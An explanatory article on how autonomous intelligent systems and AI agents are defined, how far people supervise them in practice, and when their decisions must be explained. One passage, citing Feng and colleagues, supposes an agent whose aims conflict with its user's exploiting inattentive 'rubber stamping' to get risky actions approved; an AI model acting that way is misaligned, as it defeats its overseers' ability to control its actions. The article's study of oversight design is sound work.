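# Autonomous intelligent systems: how they are defined, and how their decisions can be made explainable and acceptable to people

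## What an autonomous intelligent system is and why it is asked to explain itself

An autonomous intelligent system is artificial intelligence (AI) software that chooses and carries out actions without direct human supervision. It may control a machine, such as a car or a drone, or run only on a server. Ajit Jaokar (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, a short post on the website Data Science Central, gives a fuller definition that has circulated since at least 2022 and that he called the best he could find. In his version, the systems must also be able to make "safe, rational and human values-compatible decisions" when something unforeseen happens. Users and the people who work alongside the systems should be able to understand how the systems reach those decisions, so that users have the trust they need.

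Jaokar named no source, but almost the same sentences appear in *Autonomous Intelligent Systems and Their Safety*, a call for papers by Claude Baron and Jean-Yves Choley for the journal *Applied Sciences*. Its deadline was 31 March 2022, so it came before his post. Baron and Choley credit nobody either and may have copied an earlier text, so the original author is uncertain. The important difference is that Jaokar wrote that the systems *are* AI software, whereas Baron and Choley wrote only that they "usually embed" AI components, which allows for an autonomous system with no AI in it. Part of the wording also appeared in a 2023 call for papers on safety-critical automation, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Special Issue on Emerging Trends in Safety-Critical Issues for Intelligent Automation Systems*.

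### A description and a set of demands

The definition combines a description with a set of requirements. The description is that the system acts without direct supervision, which an engineer can check by watching how people operate it. The requirements are that its decisions should be safe, rational, compatible with human values and understandable. A system can fail to meet these requirements and still be autonomous, as when a car drives itself into a wall without supervision.

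Other definitions describe what autonomous systems do, without adding conditions about values or trust. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) defines them as systems that carry out tasks "in specified environments independent of direct human control and supervision". *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021) compared the academic literature with interviews and a focus group in industry, and found much the same definition in both: systems that perform certain tasks without human supervision. In that account, however, the environment is *unstructured*, which matters because surprises are much more likely there than in a specified environment.

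Defining autonomous systems by the requirements they should meet causes trouble. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian institute for digital research, raises this problem with the European Union's legal definition of autonomous mobile machinery. Under that definition, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as it could no longer guarantee an essential safety function, though it would be more natural to conclude that it had stopped being safe.

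A safe decision keeps the risk of harm at a level people can accept, a rational one serves the system's goals given the information it has, and a human-compatible one respects the values and norms of the people it affects. These demands can conflict. An essay in The Conversation describes a hypothetical system that looks after an elderly person with dementia who wants to go for a walk but cannot safely go alone. The system could open the door, keep it shut or call someone. Keeping it shut protects the person but limits their autonomy, while calling a relative may intrude on their privacy. Engineering cannot settle whether safety, autonomy or privacy should take priority, and bidt makes the same point about fairness and acceptable risk in general.

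### The systems in question

Most of the examples given with the definition are machines. A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates through traffic. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Innovation in autonomous systems* attributes the difficulty less to the car than to the human-driven vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around it. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes a drone, an aircraft with no pilot on board, that flies close to the surface of a parked airliner and processes images from its cameras to help maintenance engineers find defects.

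*Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) counts factory robots, guided vehicles and whole production cells as autonomous when they choose their own behaviour to reach a goal that a person has set. Care robots assist people who are old or ill. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) describes its project on such robots in *SMiLE Project explores assistance systems* (2022). The project includes a humanoid robot to help elderly people and a robotic chair for people with severe mobility impairments. Its researchers want to reduce the workload of care staff and give the people in care more independence.

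Virtual agents for training or support exist only as software. Hassani, Nahvi and Ahmadi (2016), for instance, built an "intelligent virtual environment" for improving speaking and listening skills. Practitioners put such programs in the same class as drones. One interviewee in *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* argued that pure software qualifies because software makes autonomy possible even in a robot. Aarhus University's *Autonomous Intelligent Systems* also treats software and machines alike.

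That matters more now than it did when Baron and Choley issued their call, because of the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database, and letting it work through a task in steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI Agents* describes these systems in terms very close to the older definition: they make decisions and take actions "without direct human supervision". The trade-press explainer TechTarget's *What are autonomous AI agents and which vendors offer them?* contrasts them with ordinary software agents, which react to their environment only in limited ways. The older definition covers these agents without change, but it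 is unclear whether anyone can yet build them to meet its demands. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), AI currently supplies the building blocks of intelligent systems but not the engineering principles for designing them reliably.

### Agents and supervision

In AI research, an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, which is a wider sense of the word than the recent one. IEEE's *Intelligent agent* summarises Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 account, in which an agent operates without direct human intervention (autonomy), responds to changes around it (reactivity), takes steps towards its objectives instead of only responding (proactivity), and interacts with people or other agents (social ability). *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* treats an autonomous system as a collection of agents, each with its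 own goals, that coordinate to achieve the goals of the whole. A city's traffic system could be one example.

Words such as "goal" and "decision" are technical terms here. A decision is the selection of one action from those available, and the word implies nothing about whether the software has a mind.

Supervision is harder to define, because systems rarely operate without any human oversight. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* quotes the view that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that the software itself embodies limits its designers placed on it. If every such limit counted as supervision, no system would be autonomous. The definition therefore specifies direct supervision, which means that a person watches or approves the system's actions and can intervene before they take effect. Ingenia's *Autonomous systems* (2015), an engineering magazine article,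 similarly draws the line at human intervention at "the actual point of decision".

The inspection drone is a borderline case. It carries out the inspection by itself while an operator watches, ready to step in if something unexpected happens. *What is an intelligent system?* calls it a "supervised autonomous system", which is close to a contradiction if the definition is read strictly. Competing legal and technical definitions resolve such cases differently.

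### Automation and autonomy

Autonomy requires more than a lack of supervision. A fire alarm sounds and an airbag inflates with no human in control, but engineers do not ordinarily call them autonomous. bidt uses these examples to show that autonomy also involves a task so complex that designers can no longer explicitly program what the system should do in every situation.

An airbag controller has roughly one job, which is to inflate the bag when a sensor measures deceleration above a set threshold. An engineer can write that rule in one line and test it on both sides of the threshold. Nobody can do that for a self-driving car crossing a city, where a mattress may lie in the road or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. The developers have to give the car a general way to choose a response, often one learned from data, so they cannot always predict what it will do.

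Everyday usage is looser than this. Modern drones can take off, land and fly between preset points without human intervention, and people often call this autonomous flight. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich considers that label misleading and prefers "highly automated". *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) distinguishes autonomy from "mere automation" by whether a system can keep pursuing its task despite inconsistent information and unforeseen situations, as increasingly autonomous systems do. The roboticist David Lane takes a more permissive view, reported in Ingenia, that autonomy begins with the better domestic washing machines, which can "decide" on a suitable wash.

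Lane's usage is harmless in a discussion of markets, but it blurs the distinction that determines whether a machine needs to explain itself. A washing machine with a fixed set of cycles doesn't need to, because its manual can cover everything it does. Neither does an airbag, which people trust because engineers have tested its one response many times.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it does what it should under the conditions in which people use it. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and people may trust a system whether or not it is trustworthy. Trust and trustworthiness therefore call for different kinds of evidence. The survey *Dave…I can assure you …that it’s going to be all right …* (2017) distinguishes "hard assurances", structured evidence that a system works according to its design specification, from "soft assurances", which are meant to affect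 how far users trust it. Hard assurances are used for certification, but users often understand little of them, so a certified system can still leave its users uneasy.

People can also use a system without trusting it. In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt acknowledges the research that links trust to use but points out that people already rely on systems they do not trust, as when they accept unreasonable privacy policies to use an app or a website. The number of users is therefore poor evidence that people trust a system, and even poorer evidence that it is trustworthy.

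A careful designer wants warranted trust, meaning that people rely on the system where it is reliable and only there. Over-reliance occurs when someone accepts a wrong decision. The definition requires "the necessary trust" but doesn't specify whether that trust must be warranted. If any trust is enough, a reassuring but false explanation of a decision works as well as a true one. Warranted trust requires explanations that help people tell the system's good decisions from its bad ones, and these are much harder to build.

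Here, an explanation is an account given to a particular person of why a system acted, did not act or would act in a certain way. A log of sensor readings is not an explanation for most people, though an engineer might construct one from it. The Conversation gives the example of disaster relief software that sends a rescuer to a place that seems pointless to the rescuer but is right for the operation as a whole. Without the reason, the rescuer is unlikely to trust the instruction.

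### From unforeseen circumstances to explanation

Neither Jaokar nor Baron and Choley spelled out why autonomy in particular should create a need for explanation, but roughly the following argument connects their demands.

1. Designers cannot list in advance how the system should respond to every circumstance it will meet.
2. People who use the system, or who live or work near it, therefore cannot rely on a list of its behaviours.
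3. Someone who knows the reasons on which the system acts can judge how it will act in a case that is on no list.
4. That judgement gives the person grounds for trusting the system, or for declining to.

From these it follows that the system, or the people responsible for it, should be able to supply its reasons.

The claim that no list can be complete is partly true by definition, because an unforeseen circumstance is one for which the designers specified no response and ran no test. How often such circumstances arise is a question of fact, and the answer depends on the task and the place. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes that autonomous systems work well within defined and controlled situations, where a nearly complete list may be feasible. Outside those situations, even small tasks become complicated. Ingenia reports an example from the roboticist Michael Beetz, in which a robot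 is told to pour something out of a pot. The right action depends on what the pot contains and whether it has a lid, and the robot must also work out how to grip the pot and when to stop pouring.

If the list has gaps, nobody can look up how the system will behave in them. People might still be able to rely on a long record of good performance or a mathematical proof instead of an explanation. An essay in The Conversation mentions that it might be possible to prove that a car will never accelerate when it knows another car is directly ahead, which would cover countless situations without listing any of them. The essay also treats recourse, meaning some way for people to get compensation when a system harms them, as a prerequisite of trust alongside explanation. To show that explanation is indispensable, the argument would need a further premise that these alternatives fall short.

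The step from knowing a system's reasons to judging new cases is the one that most needs empirical evidence. It is also partly conceptual, since reasons are more general than the actions they produce. Suppose a drone turns back because its battery holds only just enough charge for the flight home. A person who knows this can expect it to turn back sooner in a headwind, even if no one has mentioned headwinds. But the inference works only if low charge really caused the drone to turn back and the same consideration will govern its behaviour next time. An explanation that names the actual cause is called faithful. Engineers have to examine a given system to find out whether its explanations are faithful, and psychologists have to find out whether ordinary users then draw the right conclusion about the headwind.

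Almost by definition, a person who can judge where a system will act well has good reason to rely on it there. Whether people actually trust systems on this basis needs testing, because trust may follow a confident tone or a friendly design as readily as an accurate forecast of what the system will do. Nobody had run the relevant experiments when the essay in The Conversation appeared, and it describes its list of prerequisites for trust, which includes explanation, as "educated guesses". The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, considers explanatory outputs useful "precisely when" they improve people's appropriate reliance on the machine or strengthen stakeholders' confidence in its developers' claims about it.

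## Deciding whether a system is autonomous, and to what degree

Regulators and companies have separate rules for systems that act without supervision, so someone has to decide which systems those are. Definitions differ, and the same drone can be autonomous under an international robotics standard but not under European aviation law. Four questions about how a system operates reveal most of these differences.

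1. Is anyone watching? A person is watching if they can see what the system is doing while it does it. Someone who reads the log the next morning is not.
2. Can anyone intervene in time? That takes a means of stopping or correcting the system, and enough time to use it before the action takes effect.
3. Who sets the goal, and who makes the plan? The goal is the result the system should bring about, and the plan is the series of actions that leads to it. A person nearly always sets the goal, so systems differ mainly in who makes the plan.
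4. Could the designers have listed the responses in advance? If they could, the system is automated in the way an airbag is, even if nobody supervises it.

Here, a system is autonomous when it makes the plan itself, its designers could not have listed its responses in advance, and nobody is both watching and able to intervene in time. A person who must approve each action before it takes effect counts as watching and able to intervene.

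### What each definition turns on

Wooldridge and Jennings require an autonomous agent to work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and to control at least part of what it does. Autonomy in this sense depends on who makes the plan and carries it out, so a person can watch the agent without making it less autonomous, provided they don't have to step in. ISO 8373, the international standard vocabulary for robotics, similarly defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", where "intended" implies that people set the goal.

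To separate agents from ordinary software, Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as part of an environment that it senses and acts on "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", with its actions affecting what it senses later. The agent's goals can be designed into it by somebody else. The condition about later sensing excludes more software, such as a payroll program, whose output doesn't normally change its next input. The payroll program also runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A thermostat meets the definition because switching on the heating changes the temperature it reads. Franklin and Graesser accept this result and consider their class too large to be useful without further conditions. One such condition is that the designers could not have listed the system's responses, which excludes the thermostat because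 it has only two, on and off.

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, is much stricter. It defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal, or the field of use it was meant for, "without external intervention, control or oversight". By this definition, a car that drives itself across a city to an address its passenger chose is only automated, because the passenger set the goal. To be autonomous, the car would have to be able to switch, for example, from carrying passengers to delivering parcels without anyone's permission.

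Definitions in transport law depend more on human supervision. Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 on drones, an operation is autonomous if the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously if it is "controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle" and neither it nor its surroundings are "monitored by an individual with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

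The two laws can classify the same system differently because the European rule depends on whether a person can intervene, while the British Act depends on whether a person is monitoring in order to intervene. A drone with a working control link isn't autonomous under the European rule, even if its pilot isn't watching it. A car can be autonomous under the British Act with a licensed driver in the front seat, as long as that person isn't monitoring the road. The laws probably differ because the European legislature had to settle whether an aircraft could get beyond its pilot's control, while the British one had to settle who is responsible for the driving.

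The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold for autonomy. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition, issued in February 2025, exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement, but include a system that needs a person to type in every input, provided that the output is not "explicitly and exactly specified by a human". This is close to asking whether the designers could have listed the responses. A chatbot that only responds to prompts is autonomous enough to qualify, so the word "autonomy" in the Act distinguishes AI from ordinary software rather than identifying machines that run unsupervised.

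AI companies have added their own definitions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and compared the wording used by two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises how little the user has to do. Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which focuses on who makes the plan. An agent that plans everything itself but asks permission at each step fits Anthropic's wording better than OpenAI's.

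### Five systems under eight tests

The verdicts depend on how people use each system, so the table assumes a fixed set-up for each. All five systems use learned models to help choose their actions.

The survey drone photographs a quarry and steers itself around the cranes while a remote pilot watches, holding the controls. The robotaxi carries passengers around a city with nobody in the driver's seat, and its remote staff answer its questions but neither watch it drive nor steer it. The care robot fetches things for a nursing home resident, and a carer in another room can stop it from a phone. The training agent holds practice conversations with a language learner, and a teacher reads the transcripts at the end of the week. The coding agent fixes a fault in a program, running each command only after its user approves it.

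A verdict in brackets extends the test of a law or standard to a system outside its scope.

| Definition | What decides it | Survey drone | Robotaxi | Care robot | Training agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | Who makes the plan and carries it out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Whose agenda it pursues, built-in goals included | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
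| ISO 8373 | Who makes the plan and carries it out | Yes | Yes | Yes | (Yes) | (No) |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Who sets the goal | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | Whether anyone can intervene | No | (Yes) | (No) | (Yes) | (No) |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Whether anyone is watching, ready to intervene | (No) | Yes | (Yes) | (Yes) | (No) |
| EU AI Act | Whether a person specified the output exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
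| The four questions together | Planning, open-ended responses and no direct supervision | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

ISO/IEC 22989 and the AI Act don't separate the five systems, because none of the systems can change its own goal or field of use, and all of them produce outputs that nobody specified exactly. Neither document helps to sort real products by how much supervision they receive.

The definitions differ most on the drone. It counts as autonomous under the two academic definitions and the robotics standard because it makes its own plan and carries it out unaided. It doesn't count as autonomous under either transport law, because the pilot is watching and can take over. A manufacturer could therefore correctly call the drone autonomous in a robotics catalogue and tell an aviation authority that it isn't.

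The care robot fails the European test for drones because the carer can stop it, but it passes the British test for cars because the carer isn't monitoring it. It is autonomous on the four questions, because a carer in another room will usually learn about a spilled cup of hot tea only after it has spilled.

The coding agent needs the user's approval to run each command. Franklin and Graesser's formal definition does not mention approval, but they wrote that an agent should not need anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. It is debatable whether an agent that needs permission to act meets that description.

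These definitions suit different purposes, and none is the only correct one. Franklin and Graesser quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which describes the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". An engineer checking whether a flight controller can cope with gusts doesn't need to know whether the pilot is watching, but an investigator asking who could have prevented a crash does.

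### Five roles for the user

Knowing whether a system is autonomous isn't enough for a designer to decide how often it should stop and ask. Engineers have used graded scales for this since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The engineering society SAE later published levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". It distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user, meaning the person or other agent that made the request.

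The running example uses the same model, tools, computer and request throughout. The user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

When the user is an *operator*, they plan and do the research. The agent suggests search terms, completes lines of code, and summarises a report when the user clicks a button. It acts only when the user asks it to or accepts a suggestion.

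When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can see all the agent's work, change it directly and take over at any time.

When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and does the work over a long stretch, but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over or edit the text directly.

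When the user is an *approver*, the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or is about to do something consequential. For example, it might propose a short report in bullet points and ask the user to confirm, whereas an agent whose user is a consultant would ask what they wanted from the report.

When the user is an *observer*, the agent delivers the finished report without asking anything. The user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

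Direct supervision decreases gradually along this scale, from an operator who supervises everything to an observer whose only control is the off-switch. In between, an agent may work unsupervised for half an hour, put a decision to the user, and then carry on alone, so whether it is autonomous depends on which part of the task one looks at.

### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. They also describe an agent that has little power to act, since it can only call a calculator, but a good deal of autonomy, since it runs in the background all day without supervision.

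The claim is convincing about limiting autonomy, since developers can always restrict a capable agent, as the five versions of the research agent demonstrate. But they have much less freedom to give an agent more autonomy than its abilities support. Feng and colleagues say that a less capable agent can behave autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. On other tasks, a weak agent given a high level of autonomy will mostly fail.

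Their proposed test for measuring autonomy also mixes the two. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user begins to help, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by gradually doing more, until the agent reaches that rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round because it cannot do the task or because its developers made it wait for permission, and the resulting level doesn't distinguish between these causes. An evaluator would have to record why the agent needed help as well as how much.

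A more recent proposal makes the separation explicit by grading each system twice. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, work for the oil company ExxonMobil and object that the five user roles come with no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might happen if it goes wrong. Their capability scale runs from a model that returns a result when called to a system that could run an entire operation. Their permission scale has five levels:

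1. The agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
2. It gives advice, and people take all the actions.
3. It acts under supervision, with approval, a way of reversing the action or some other safeguard.
4. It pursues a goal within limits that people fixed beforehand, and nobody approves the individual steps.
5. It makes and carries out decisions within policies that the organisation authorised in advance.

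Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. They then consider the possible damage, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and lower the level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at the lowest level, the company should redesign the system before using it.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that handles live readings from drilling sensors. It could plan and finish the repairs alone, but the company has a person supervise them because an uncontrolled repair job can corrupt downstream data. The company lets it act, rather than only advise, because staff can check its results and reverse its repairs. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It could act under supervision, but the company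 limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

These cases support the idea that permission should depend on consequences, but they are only two examples, both chosen by the company that devised the scheme. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much judgements vary between applications for future work. Until someone tests whether independent reviewers assign the same levels, the scales offer a structured way to argue about a system but shouldn't be treated as reliable measurements.

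Zheng and colleagues also disagree with Feng and colleagues about simple systems. The calculator agent that runs in the background would probably rank at the bottom of ExxonMobil's capability scale, which would limit it to answering when a person calls it. Feng and colleagues see nothing odd in letting it run unattended. Zheng and colleagues say elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with the limit they place on such systems.

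Equating autonomy with risk causes a similar problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses the five user roles as one factor in a risk rating for companies. It places any agent whose user is only an observer in the highest of three risk tiers, whatever the agent does. This rule is cautious for an agent that moves money, but it would also require the strictest controls for an agent that does arithmetic or checks every few minutes that a server is running, which poses very little danger.

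### How closely people supervise agents in practice

Users decide how to use the controls that designers choose to offer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people do this in interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

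Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

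That is plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. They come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approval.

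Among the tool calls made through the programming interface, 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also includes an unknown number of tests and simulations, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where work is unusually easy to check.

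People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is less practical when a task has more steps. Claude Code partly made up for the reduced supervision by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

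The study also suggests that autonomy is partly separate from capability. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This rise was smooth, whereas we would expect a jump with each new Anthropic model if capability alone determined how long people let the agent run. The evidence is indirect, since the user base and the tasks were also changing, and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January.

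*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, June 2026) measures who makes the decisions in Claude Code, using about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with around eight when users kept control of execution and around 16 when they left the planning to Claude.

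So in ordinary use, people still decide what coding agents should do and mostly leave them to work out how. This applies only to interactive sessions. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity and where one would expect the least supervision. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns, which suggests that long jobs may be supervised much less. But the figure depends on how Jellyfish defined "low", and the company, which sells software for managing engineering teams, has a commercial interest in the subject.

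### Grading a product instead of a task

The autonomy level of Claude Code, or of a certain model of drone, depends partly on how people use it. If the user of the coding agent in the table switches off the approvals and goes to a meeting, the agent becomes autonomous by the four questions, Wooldridge and Jennings's account and the British test, although its software has not changed. It still does not count as autonomous under the European test for drones if the user can halt it from a phone. Anthropic accordingly treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, how the user oversees it and the design of the product.

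A system's autonomy also depends on its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser point out that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the developer then gave the agent access to a database, the certificate would lapse until the outside body had examined the agent again.

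Grading a system's parts separately can understate how autonomous the whole is. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component can only complete tasks that someone defines for it. Together, the components can take an instruction to find and fix gaps, work out the causes and start the repairs, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system a level higher than any of its parts.

A useful classification therefore describes the job the system is doing. From the description "Fixes faults in the test copy of the website, all commands auto-approved, nobody at the screen, changes go live only after review", an auditor can answer the four questions and easily see when the answers have changed. The label "Coding agent, level 4" contains very little of that information.

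### Supervisors who cannot act in time

An organisation can put a person in charge of a system without giving them any real chance to stop it. To intervene, the person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and act before the system does harm. Suppose the person behind the wheel of a self-driving car is reading a message and needs four seconds to look up, grasp the situation and brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 55 metres in that time, so they can't help a pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead. Counting them as a supervisor would mean treating the car as supervised when nobody can intervene in time.

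The time a supervisor has to correct an action depends on whether anyone can reverse it. A coding agent can change a file much faster than its user can read the change, but if the file is under version control, the user can undo the change the next day. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where a correction the next day would be useless. A supervisor who checks once an hour may therefore be adequate for the coding agent but provide only nominal oversight of the chemical process.

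A system that requires approval waits for the user, so the user doesn't have to react quickly, but they may still approve actions without thinking about them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role, and raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. They also note that an agent that needs only a click to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it by itself. Lassiter and Bent report a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

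Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but people's tendency to rubber-stamp approvals also supports its argument. In its data, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These data don't establish that monitoring works, because they can't include mistakes that nobody noticed and don't show how many interruptions came before the damage. An organisation can test whether its own supervisors could act in time by staging a harmless fault without warning them and measuring how long they take to respond.

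## Specifying what the system must explain, and to whom

After deciding how much a system may do alone, a developer decides what it should have to explain. Some systems don't need to explain anything. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) reviews research on systems in which people and software agents work together, and distinguishes cases where explanation is unhelpful, beneficial or critical.

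Explanation is critical when people cannot do their part of the task without it. A tutoring program has to tell a student why an answer is wrong, or the student learns nothing. If a search-and-rescue system only recommends where to send a team, the commander needs to know the reasons for the advice to decide whether to accept it. Explanation is also critical if people would otherwise refuse to use the system.

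Explanation is useful but not essential when the system would do its job equally well without it. For example, doctors may already rely on a diagnostic program because of its excellent record, but researchers could still learn about the disease from its explanations.

Rosenfeld and Richardson consider explanations unhelpful at both ends of the scale of robot control. The operator of a remote-controlled robot already knows why it moved. They suggest that a robot with full control needs no explanation either, "particularly if the reason for the decision is obvious". The obviousness seems to matter here, not the full control. People need no explanation when a robotaxi stops at a red light, but they do when it stops in the middle of an empty junction. Rosenfeld and Richardson also take two conditions from the machine-learning researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, and these are better guides.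 People can do without an explanation if a bad result would have no significant consequences, or if everyone already accepts and trusts the decision.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Many companies and public bodies have adopted the principle that AI should be explicable. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues instead that the need for an explanation should depend on the particular decision and the harm it could do, whatever kind of system makes it. A rejected loan applicant should be given reasons whether a bank clerk or a program made the decision, but nobody is owed an explanation of how software sorts holiday photographs, however opaque it is.

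Robbins also argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. The "catch" in his title is his claim that people who know this could write those considerations into ordinary automation and would not need machine learning.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that to justify a recommendation fully, an expert has to show how it follows from the causal relationships in the field and the principles for acting on them. Medicine often lacks that knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining how it reaches its results.

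Robbins is right about stakes, and his point makes a specification shorter. The developer of a care robot can go through its actions and ask which could hurt or wrong somebody. That list would include refusing to bring a resident's medicine, but probably not bringing the newspaper. His catch is less convincing, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. Nobody could write down everything that matters when moving around a frail person, but a carer who learns that the robot squeezed past a walking frame because that was the shortest route knows at once that something is wrong.

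London's argument is strongest when a system operates under the conditions in which it was tested. Rosenfeld and Richardson report Doshi-Velez and Kim's reply that designers cannot test a system in every possible situation. They also cite work by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues on text classifiers that relied on a document's heading instead of its content. Such a classifier will score well if the test documents have the same sort of headings as the training documents, but an explanation can expose the weakness before the headings change.

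This reply shows that tests leave gaps, but it doesn't show that explanations fill them. People can ask the system what it would do in another situation only if someone thinks of that situation. Residents and carers will think of some that the designers missed, such as a visitor bringing a dog. When nobody has imagined a situation, people can only extrapolate from earlier, faithful explanations, as in the example of the drone and the headwind.

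So the reply supports requiring explanations as well as tests for a machine that moves around people's homes. It gives much weaker support for requiring explanations from a program that reads X-rays, if the scanners and kinds of patient are the same as in the program's trial and the hospital checks that they have not changed. Philosophers still disagree about the general question. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, takes the opposite side from Robbins and London.

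### Who will ask, and what they will ask

If the system does have to explain its decisions, its specification should first identify who will want explanations. Rosenfeld and Richardson divide these people into regular users, expert users and outside bodies such as regulators. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) lists more interested parties, including auditors, data providers and the people about whom a system makes decisions. A developer may find an explanation extremely helpful that a regular user finds useless. Explanations can also be dangerous if they reach the wrong people. For example, a detailed account of why a security system let someone through would help the next attacker. The system's specification should therefore also state who must not receive an explanation.

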